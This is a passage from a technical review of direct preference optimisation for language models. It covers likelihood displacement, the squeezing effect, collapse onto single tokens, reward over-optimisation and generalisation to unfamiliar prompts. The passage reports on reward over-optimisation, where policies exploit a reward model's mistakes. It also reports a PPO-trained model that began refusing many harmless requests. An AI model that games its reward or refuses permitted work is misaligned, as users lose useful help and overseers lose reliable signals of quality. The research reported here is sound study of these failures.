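Here $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of a response. The score has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score means the chosen and rejected responses are more similar, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The derivation assumes training can adjust each hidden embedding separately and describes only the immediate effect of a training step, so the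 score needed an empirical test.

Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each. Ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen responses became much less likely after training on the highest-scoring subsets and more likely after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, the measure that follows from Pal and colleagues' diagnosis, did not predict displacement. Their diagnosis therefore seems right for the near-identical pairs they studied but too narrow for ordinary preference data, where two responses can share few words and still have similar representations in the network.

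The CHES score partly measures response length. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models have positive inner products, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms. For example, if the chosen response's summed embedding has norm 10 and its cosine with the rejected response's sum is 0.9, the score is −10 when the rejected sum also has norm 10 and +35 when it has norm 15. In the high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer. Some of the score's success in predicting displacement may therefore come from length, which is why Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version to filter data.

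*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a simpler version of the similarity argument. It compares how a training step on a preference pair affects a lightly edited copy of the chosen response and an independently written response. The step had almost no effect on the independent response. The paper calls the influence between similar responses "semantic spillover" and suggests it as a cause of displacement.

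### Training a model to refuse

The most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment* comes from Razin and colleagues' attempt to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred response when both had the same label. The researchers then trained each model on its pairs with DPO.

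The training reduced refusals instead of increasing them. Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Safety training often balances refusal against helpfulness, but this training had no helpfulness goal that could explain the drop.

The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Like the preference for "No" over "Never", these pairs contrast two ways of refusing and contain little information about whether to refuse. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

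Razin and colleagues then ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which raised the refusal rate. Keeping all the data and adding an SFT retention term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals by less. Filtering worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs and failed beyond that. Most of the remaining pairs contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only those pairs, without computing any embeddings. Xu and colleagues' safety experiments support this, since their DPO model became much safer when they removed pairs whose two responses had the same safety label.

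This result counts against the explanation that DPO fails because it trains on other models' responses, since each model had generated its own training data. But the dataset was still fixed, so proponents of fresh responses can reply that online DPO would have caught the compliant answers as they appeared. The result also counts against the equivalence view, because a policy that moves from refusing to complying has moved away from the behavior labeled as preferred.

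Catastrophic displacement is probably not the usual case. Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, where many responses are acceptable. They suspect that reported losses in mathematics are another catastrophic case, because few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so lost probability will almost always go to a wrong one. But a correct solution can be worded in many ways, and some of the probability may go to rewordings.

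### The squeezing effect

Unrelated text also becomes less likely, which similarity does not explain. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other prompts and random sentences. All of these became less likely as DPO training continued. The direct effect of training on the pairs was too weak to account for this, so Ren and Sutherland looked for something else that was gaining probability.

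Their explanation starts from softmax. Suppose a training step pushes down the log-probability of one token, $y$. With a step size of η, the scores change as follows:

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

Every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of these tokens gets the largest increase. The next table shows one step with η = 1 and four possible tokens.

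| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| After pushing D down | 80.3% | 13.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| After pushing A down | 59.5% | 28.0% | 11.3% | 1.2% |

Pushing D down takes less than one percentage point from D, yet A gains ten, nearly all of it from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved that, in a simple classifier, the token pushed down always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The rest tend to lose when the distribution is concentrated on a few tokens, as it usually is in a language model. The effect is strongest when the token pushed down was already unlikely. Pushing A down instead raises the probability of all the other tokens.

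This is one reason the source of the responses matters. If the model being trained wrote the rejected response, it assigns the response's tokens fairly high probability, so pushing them down frees probability for several alternatives. If another model wrote the response, many of its tokens may already be very unlikely under the model being trained, and pushing them down further concentrates probability on the tokens that were already most likely, good or bad.

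To check this in language models, Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while everything else they tracked fell. The model was becoming more certain of its top choice, which they suggest may lead to repeated phrases. However, the sum measures certainty only along the chosen response, and a more certain model is not necessarily a worse one. Eight epochs is also a long training run for DPO.

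In a better test, Ren and Sutherland changed the condition that should cause squeezing. Before DPO, they trained a model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. At that point, the model won 47% of comparisons against one that had imitated only the chosen responses, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four epochs of DPO, its win rate was 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Their top-choice measure also rose more slowly for this model, as the theory predicts.

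#### An objection

Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing can't be the full explanation. Ren and Sutherland's proof considers only the downward push, but DPO always pushes another response up at the same time. When both pushes act on the same next-token prediction, the terms that cause squeezing cancel exactly, so the chosen token's score rises, the rejected token's score falls and the other scores don't change. In the four-token example, a preference for B over D would raise B from 20% to 41%. Razin and colleagues proved that in this simple setting, with hidden embeddings fixed, the chosen response never becomes less likely.

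Ren and Sutherland accept that the pushes cancel when they act on the same context, but think squeezing still dominates when the contexts differ. The contexts nearly always differ in long responses, because every token after the point where the two responses diverge follows different text. The two accounts therefore seem to describe different parts of the process. Embedding similarity explains displacement even in one-token responses, and squeezing helps explain why long training runs on other models' responses lower the probability of almost everything.

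#### Whether the fall corrects itself

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that the squeezing effect should grow during training, because rejected responses keep getting less likely and each push then acts on a lower probability. The DPO gradient also shrinks as the margin widens, which counteracts this growth. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that also process images, finds that the gradient often does not shrink enough. Squeezing then comes from "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers very unlikely. The paper concludes that the cause is the failure to regulate this part of the gradient, not an inherent flaw in preference optimisation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes squeezing to the downward pushes, which in its analysis make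 the model's prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply.

Measurements suggest that once a chosen response becomes less likely during DPO training, it rarely recovers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch became even less likely in each of the next three. With a modified loss, only 4.21% did, so the steady decline comes from DPO's loss and not from preference data in general.

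### Collapse onto a single token

In the most extreme case, most of the lost probability goes to one meaningless token. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving. The model put the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but when it generated text, it wrote almost nothing except the fragment "textt". This token had received 89% of the probability that training took from other tokens. Under the same training, 14 of 17 base models collapsed onto one token or the forms of one word.

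Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the final hidden embeddings. Much of the change in these embeddings during training was a single vector, which they call the common-mode offset. It was nearly the same across positions, prompts, and chosen and rejected responses. In four collapsing runs, adding this vector to the original model lowered the scores of both responses by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. The offset therefore barely changes a loss that depends only on the difference, so almost nothing stops it from growing.

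The offset causes harm because it also raises the score of any token whose unembedding vector points the same way. Li and colleagues define the dose at each position as the boost to one such token divided by the original model's preference for its top choice. Once the dose exceeds 1, the offset alone can put the unwanted token on top. In their untreated runs, a token never took over most positions while the median dose was below 1.

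They also tested whether the offset causes the collapse. Adding it to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while random vectors of the same length did not. Removing half of the offset's effect on the token scores of the collapsed Llama-2 model cut the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0%.

Squeezing favours tokens that are already likely, so it would not produce this outcome. The tokens that took over in these runs typically started 17 to 39 nats below the model's most likely ones.

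However, standard DPO did not collapse. The driving runs used a loss that scores each response by its average log-probability per token and has no reference model. Li and colleagues compared this loss with others on UltraFeedback pairs, starting from Llama-2-7B. SimPO, a popular DPO variant, also averages over tokens and omits the reference model. The "demand" is the margin per token at which a loss has almost stopped pushing for a larger margin, and the win rate is how often a reward model preferred the trained model's samples to the original model's.

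| Loss | Training budget | Demand, in nats per token | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

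DPO builds an offset, but it is too weak to raise any token to the top rank. DPO sums log-ratios over the whole response, so at β = 0.1 a total gap of about 50 nats brings the gradient close to zero. With an average of 182 tokens per response, that is about 0.3 nats per token, whereas the per-token loss requires an average gap of 42 nats at every token. The reference model does not explain the difference, since adding one to the per-token loss had no effect.

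*ECHO* therefore supports part of the case against the loss, since it shows that a loss that depends only on differences can fail to reflect a change that ruins the model. But it also shows that DPO with the usual β stops increasing the difference long before that happens. A much smaller β would make DPO train toward a larger difference, so the model might no longer be protected.

### Why some decline is normal

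The strongest defence of falling probabilities comes from *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), a later paper whose authors include two of DPO's inventors. It argues that chosen responses should become less likely if the reference model has first learned to imitate them, as often happens in practice. The reference model's distribution then matches that of the chosen responses, and the average change in their log-probability is

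$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

If the policy changes at all, the average log-probability of responses sampled from the reference model must fall, because the size of the fall is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Suppose the reference model gives a good and a mediocre response 50% probability each, and training changes this to 90% and 10%. The good response's log-probability rises by 0.59 nats and the mediocre one's falls by 1.61, so the average falls by 0.51 nats even though the policy has improved.

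This shows that a decline is compatible with successful training, and even with reaching the RLHF optimum, but a particular decline may still be harmful. The identity concerns an average over the reference model's responses, and it would also hold if the policy had shifted probability to terrible responses. It also can't explain the displacement that Razin and colleagues found in models without the initial SFT.

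A large drop in a long response's probability also need not be alarming, because it can leave most of the text almost as likely as before. If a 200-token response loses 10 nats evenly, each token becomes only about 5% less likely. In practice the loss is uneven. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured the change at every token after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats in either direction, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10. One such token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely. Im and colleagues think these concentrated losses explain how DPO can improve a model's writing while the chosen responses become less likely.

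### How to tell harmless displacement from harmful

The chosen response's log-probability can't separate the two cases, because it fell both in successful DPO runs and in the refusal experiment. It can also rise during a collapse. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on the driving lists, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by 0.62 nats, yet 11 of 12 saved samples mostly repeated forms of the word "crash". The margin can't separate the cases either, because it grows in all of them.

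Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs can be misleading. Across 17 of Li and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, models that ranked these pairs more accurately tended to produce writing that a reward model scored above the original model's less often (correlation −0.78). These runs included several losses that push the model much harder than DPO does, so the correlation may be weaker or absent among ordinary DPO runs.

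The most direct way to check where the probability went is to sample responses from the model before and after training and score both sets on what the training was meant to improve, for example by counting refusals, checking answers or asking a judge which response is better. If the scores hold up or improve, the lost probability has moved to acceptable responses, at least for those prompts. Counting repeated phrases is not enough. In the comparison above, SimPO at its usual setting produced almost no repetitive samples, but its outputs were strings of unrelated words and won only 7% of comparisons.

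A check that takes less compute is to measure how much next-token probability remains on the original model's ten most likely tokens at each position in a set of test responses. In the same 17 runs, this share had correlations of 0.74 and 0.87 with the win rates from two reward models. The check can detect a move toward nonsense, but it would probably miss a switch from refusing to complying, since "Sure" may well have been among those ten tokens already.

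## How DPO-trained models behave as training continues and as inputs change

A policy trained with RLHF can learn to exploit its reward model's mistakes, producing responses that score well without being good. DPO has no separate reward model, but researchers including two of its inventors showed that it has a version of the same problem. Results on how DPO models handle unfamiliar prompts are more favorable.

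### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem in RLHF. Human judgements are expensive to collect, so a fixed "gold" reward model took the place of the human labellers. Its labels served to train a second reward model, the proxy, and policies then trained against the proxy. Over-optimisation begins when the proxy's score keeps rising but the gold score starts to fall. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

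$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and of its training data. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is back at zero by $e$ times that distance. Since the KL divergence is the square of $d$, a policy whose quality peaks at 10 nats has lost all of its gains by about 74 nats, and after that it is worse than the reference model.

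In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method whose loss reaches zero once the margin is large enough. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries, using seven values of β. At several points during a single pass through the data, they had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

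All three methods over-optimised, with the win rate first rising and then falling as KL divergence increased. Most of the 6.9B runs with a small β did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. So DPO can damage a model before it has seen every preference pair once, which overfitting to repeated examples would not explain.

Larger models over-optimised less. At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its reference model than larger models did and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO did, and showed little or no over-optimisation at 6.9B.

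The formula from RLHF fitted the win rates with about half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the results are better evidence for a hump than for this formula. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 3 points, so some of the smaller dips may be noise. The hump is probably real, since it appeared with different losses and model sizes and again with Gemma 2 2B on dialogue data.

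These experiments included no PPO runs, so they can't show whether DPO over-optimises more than RLHF does. Tang and colleagues' comparison, in which online training reached a higher peak than offline training, is better evidence on that question. Someone who considers DPO and RLHF equivalent could even count the hump as support, because a method that solves the same problem as RLHF from the same limited data should share its weaknesses.

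### When to stop

Developers can't easily tell when to stop training to limit over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a checkpoint's win rate and either its DPO loss or the accuracy of its implicit reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also warns against using validation loss to decide when to stop, because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of the model's responses. Developers have to generate and judge responses from several checkpoints, including some from early in the first epoch.

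A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is at best a rough warning that the model is getting worse. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against this fall on held-out data and got another hump-shaped curve, in which moderate falls went with better summaries and large falls with worse ones. This fits the argument that some likelihood displacement is normal in successful training, but it doesn't give a general threshold for how much is too much.

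DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for long responses in its data, but penalising length did not prevent over-optimisation either. The penalty changed how win rate varied with KL divergence, but the win rate still fell eventually, and the penalty may have made over-optimisation worse. Length explained more of the variation in implicit reward in the 1B model than in the larger ones. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models with limited capacity rely on simple features such as length.

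### How a policy can over-optimise without a reward model

Offline DPO doesn't generate responses during training, so it can't exploit a reward model's errors the way PPO can. But its implicit reward is also estimated from limited data, and because that reward is computed from the policy, any error in it is also an error in the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, blame the fact that many policies minimise the DPO loss and some of them favour responses outside the data. Their smallest example shows that this ambiguity also arises when labels conflict. One label ranks response 1 above response 2, another ranks them in reverse, and response 3 appears in no label. If the reference model makes the first two equally likely, any policy that does the same minimises the DPO loss, so probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) are both optimal. The conflicting labels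 make the best margin zero rather than infinite, so a loss with a finite target would not remove the ambiguity.

They also trained a small recurrent network on sequences of three choices, where they could compute the probability of every possible sequence. After SFT on three sequences, they trained the network on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine where the probability goes.

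#### Why the restraint weakens

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why β restrains the policy less as training goes on. For a small margin $m$, the DPO loss is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(m) \approx 0.693 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

The term $-m/2$ lowers the loss as the margin $m$ grows, while the squared term raises the loss as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. When the current policy generates both responses, the gradient of the squared term is, on average, proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. Online DPO therefore includes something close to a KL penalty without explicitly computing the KL divergence.

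If the reference model generated the responses, this holds only at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are the same. Later, the squared term restrains the policy on responses the reference model would generate, and it can push probability toward other responses. In an example with four possible responses, Nguyen and colleagues compared the gradient of the squared term with that of the KL divergence. The gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when β was large. They diverged quickly as β became small and could even oppose each other, in which case the squared term pushed the policy away from the reference model. The approximation is accurate for DPO only near a margin of zero, but IPO's loss is exactly quadratic, so the argument applies to IPO at any margin.

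Rafailov and colleagues offer a more speculative reason why a small β is risky. One can read a language model's score for a token as an estimate of the reward still available if the response continues with that token. This estimate depends on the estimates for every possible next token, including tokens that never come next in the training data. When β is small, it depends mostly on the highest of these, so a single overestimate can make it too high.

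### Unfamiliar responses

Papers use "out-of-distribution" for two situations that need separate treatment. The prompt may be unlike those in the preference data, such as a cooking question put to a model trained on engineering questions, or the response may be unlike those in the data, even if the prompt is familiar. Over-optimisation and most doubts about the implicit reward mainly concern unfamiliar responses.

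Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with separate reward models trained on the same preference pairs. They measured how often each gave the chosen response the higher score. They trained on three datasets and tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows averages over the three training datasets. Guessing would score 50%.

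| Starting model | Own dataset, implicit reward | Own dataset, separate reward model | Other datasets, implicit reward | Other datasets, separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

On familiar data, DPO's implicit reward and the separate reward model were about equal, with the separate model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, the separate model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons, by 3 points on average and 7 at most. But after training on Chatbot Arena conversations, Gemma 2B's implicit reward did slightly better than the separate model on two of the five other datasets.

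These datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately with Gemma 2B. They kept the UltraFeedback prompts and had Llama 3 models write new answers to test unfamiliar responses. To test unfamiliar prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward did worse in both tests, although the second also changed the responses somewhat, because news summaries differ from Reddit summaries.

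Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit rewards and separate reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The implicit rewards did worse than the separate models when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, but equally well or better on mathematics and code, where the prompts were unfamiliar too.

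They attribute this to how the two compute a score. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, which can be similar for two responses that mean the same thing. The implicit reward adds up changes in the log-probabilities of particular tokens. Training that makes "The answer is four" more likely may leave the probability of "It's 4" unchanged, or even lower it.

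Another possible explanation is that the implicit reward is harder to learn, since the same model must both recognise good responses and write them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that is hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check: finding a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. After training, a 1-billion-parameter model could not write a single valid route, yet its implicit reward preferred the valid route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, slightly more than the 98.0% for a separate reward model.

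This is possible because the implicit reward depends on a ratio of probabilities. At β = 0.1, a valid route that becomes 22,000 times more likely gains one unit of reward. If its probability began at one in a trillion, the model will still almost never write it. This helps explain why ranking accuracy predicts so little about what a DPO model writes.

The weaker generalisation does matter if developers use the implicit reward to label new responses. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on Gemma 2B, labelling responses with either a separate reward model or the implicit reward. A first round of offline DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

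### Unfamiliar prompts

Two evaluations from 2026 tested how well DPO models answer unfamiliar prompts, which matters more to most users than how well they rank other models' responses. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student research workshop paper, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained the original LLaMA 7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of general instructions and safety data. KTO learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. ORPO adds a preference term to SFT and uses no reference model.

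The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that Llama 3.1 70B judged at least as good as the reference answers. Proactivity means offering guidance or a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request. Diversity is a separate score for how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ. Each row for unfamiliar prompts averages two test sets.

| | SFT | DPO | PPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
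| Factuality, familiar prompts | 74 | 77 | 78 | 80 | 78 |
| Factuality, unfamiliar prompts | 68 | 76 | 67 | 76 | 72 |
| Safety, familiar prompts | 86 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 93 |
| Safety, unfamiliar prompts | 50 | 95 | 92 | 79 | 70 |
| Proactivity, familiar prompts | 54 | 94 | 67 | 86 | 73 |
| Proactivity, unfamiliar prompts | 5 | 69 | 39 | 30 | 21 |
| Conciseness, familiar prompts | 61 | 43 | 62 | 40 | 62 |
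| Conciseness, unfamiliar prompts | 53 | 28 | 56 | 35 | 49 |
| Diversity, familiar prompts | 47 | 47 | 48 | 46 | 49 |
| Diversity, unfamiliar prompts | 52 | 51 | 52 | 50 | 53 |

On unfamiliar prompts, DPO matched PPO in safety and beat it in factuality and proactivity. Its main weakness was long answers, which also help explain its high proactivity score. The DPO model was trained for five epochs at β = 0.1, so DPO does not always ruin a model within one epoch. However, the training set was small, and Janiak and colleagues report no earlier checkpoints, which might have been better still. They also had to keep PPO's KL divergence below 6, because the model began to refuse many harmless requests beyond that point.

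The scores above comparing PPO with DPO conflict with a second set of results in the paper's appendix, in which PPO is slightly more factual than DPO on unfamiliar prompts and far less concise. The safety results do not have this inconsistency, but they depend on the starting model. With Qwen2, DPO gave harmful answers to 7% of harmful requests from the familiar test set and 42% of those from each of the two unfamiliar sets. KTO gave harmful answers to 17% and 16% of the requests in the unfamiliar sets. There was no PPO run with Qwen2.

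Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used newer models and changed the subject matter more sharply. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using only Reddit data for both SFT and preference training, then tested them on Reddit posts and news articles. The table shows how often GPT-5 nano preferred the model's summary to the reference summary.

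| Training | Llama, Reddit posts | Llama, news | Olmo, Reddit posts | Olmo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 39.0% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 48.2% | 41.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 51.1% | 42.8% |

On news, the three preference methods are within 2 points of each other with either model, so the choice between them would hardly have mattered to someone who wants news summaries. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods transfer poorly, pointing to the 32-point drop for Llama with DPO, but that drop is large because DPO did so well on Reddit posts. PPO has no drop with Llama because it made the model worse than SFT on the task it was trained on, which suggests a badly tuned run.

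The SFT stage mattered much more. When SFT included news summaries as well as Reddit ones, Llama's win rate on news rose to 68.5% after DPO on Reddit preferences, compared with 58.1% for PPO and 60.7% for GRPO. Without any SFT, DPO reached only 38.3%.

DPO also performed well when Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on answers to engineering questions and tested it on cooking questions. It won 61.5% of comparisons, against 58.1% for PPO and 62.0% for GRPO. However, the judge may have been too lenient. For example, when asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model produced a confident explanation about controlling fat and preventing smoke and oven fires. The untrained model's answer was that the vegetables flavour the gravy.

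DPO's clearer disadvantage in this work was less varied output. When Llama models each wrote 16 summaries of the same text, the DPO model's summaries were more alike in meaning than those from the PPO and GRPO models. Janiak and colleagues found almost no difference in diversity between DPO and PPO, so the effect may depend on the task or the model.

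## Why online training might beat offline training

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, online training performed better than offline training even though the model that labelled its responses had learned from the same preference pairs as the offline policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this is odd, because processing data can lose information about its source but never add any (a theorem known as the data processing inequality). So neither a reward model trained on the pairs nor new responses from the policy can add information about people's preferences beyond what the pairs already contain.

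Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under ideal conditions. The reward model and the policy's implicit reward must be able to express the same set of reward functions, training must find the exact optimum, and the policy must be able to represent it. Under these conditions, the two methods reach the same policy regardless of the number of preference pairs or their coverage.

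They tried to reproduce these conditions with Pythia models and Reddit summaries. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, was trained on the same pairs and had just one extra layer. Online and offline training both used the DPO loss, with identical settings and the same number of steps. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. The policy generated a whole dataset at a time, so this was closer to iterative DPO than to online training with new responses at every step.

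Online DPO still had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher when GPT-4o was the judge. When a model had already finished offline DPO, online DPO also improved it more than a second offline epoch did.

The data processing inequality limits how much any training method can learn from the preference pairs, but a given method may learn less than that. A good explanation of why online training might do better therefore has to identify what stops offline DPO from using all the information in its pairs.

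### Poor coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that DPO needs much better coverage than RLHF. They measure coverage by the largest factor by which a policy makes any response more likely than the data source does. If the reference model wrote the data, this factor is

$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Global coverage requires a single limit on $C$ that holds for every possible policy. One possible policy puts all its probability on the reference model's least likely response, so the limit is very large for a language model. If that response has a log-probability of −40, the limit must be at least 2 × 10¹⁷. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference model.

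Suppose the learned rewards have an average squared error of ε on responses from the reference model. The resulting policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective is then at most a constant multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, with the global $C$ for DPO and the much smaller local $C$ for RLHF. RLHF can use the local $C$ because its policy has to stay close to the reference model. If all the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference model can gain at most 2R in reward, and each nat of KL divergence lowers the objective by β. The best policy's KL divergence from the reference model is therefore at most 2R/β.

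DPO has no such limit, even when its implicit reward is almost perfect on the data. Suppose the reference model writes responses 1 and 2 half the time each and never writes response 3. Responses 1 and 2 are equally good, so the reference model is already the best policy. If both implicit rewards are too low by 0.01 and β = 0.1, responses 1 and 2 each fall to a probability of 45.2%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to response 3. The KL divergence is then infinite, because the reference model never writes response 3. But the DPO loss is still at its minimum, because the two errors cancel in the margin.

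This counterexample is stronger than Xu and colleagues', which assumed that one response always beats the other and therefore that the difference in reward is infinite. It still requires the reference model to give response 3 a probability of zero. If the reference model wrote response 3 once in a billion samples, the KL divergence would be about 1.7 nats.

RLHF's advantage also depends on limiting the reward model's scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unlimited scores could lead RLHF to response 3 as well, but note that developers usually clip or normalise rewards. Even with the limit, the guarantee is loose. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence can reach 20 nats, enough for a policy to always give a response that the reference model would write once in 485 million samples.

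The theorem offers an explanation for why RLHF might beat DPO. A reward model with limited scores can't express all the reward functions that DPO's implicit reward can, so the proof that the two methods are equivalent doesn't apply. This restriction keeps RLHF's policy where the information about preferences is reliable, even though RLHF has no more of that information than DPO.

#### Adding the missing penalty

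If the missing restriction explains the gap, adding it should help DPO. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and estimates a KL penalty from new responses sampled from the current policy. These responses need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model. The table shows results for Reddit summaries, judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Training | Win rate | KL divergence, in nats |
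|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved the win rate by 4 to 6 points, with standard deviations of up to 2.5 points across three runs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO, with only the last four layers trained.

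HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues conclude that coverage may not fully explain why online RLHF works, and suggest that separate reward models may also generalise better.

Swamy and colleagues give two further reasons to doubt that weak regularisation explains the whole gap. SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference model, and their own online and offline runs used the same regulariser but got different results. The second reason is weaker than it looks because, as Song and colleagues point out, DPO enforces its KL regularisation only on the kind of responses in its data, so the same regulariser may work better with more recently sampled responses.

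#### When poor coverage does no harm

DPO also does not always need data that covers every individual response, because networks generalise. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in these features. Response 2 lies halfway between the other two, so training on responses 1 and 2 also determines how the policy treats response 3.

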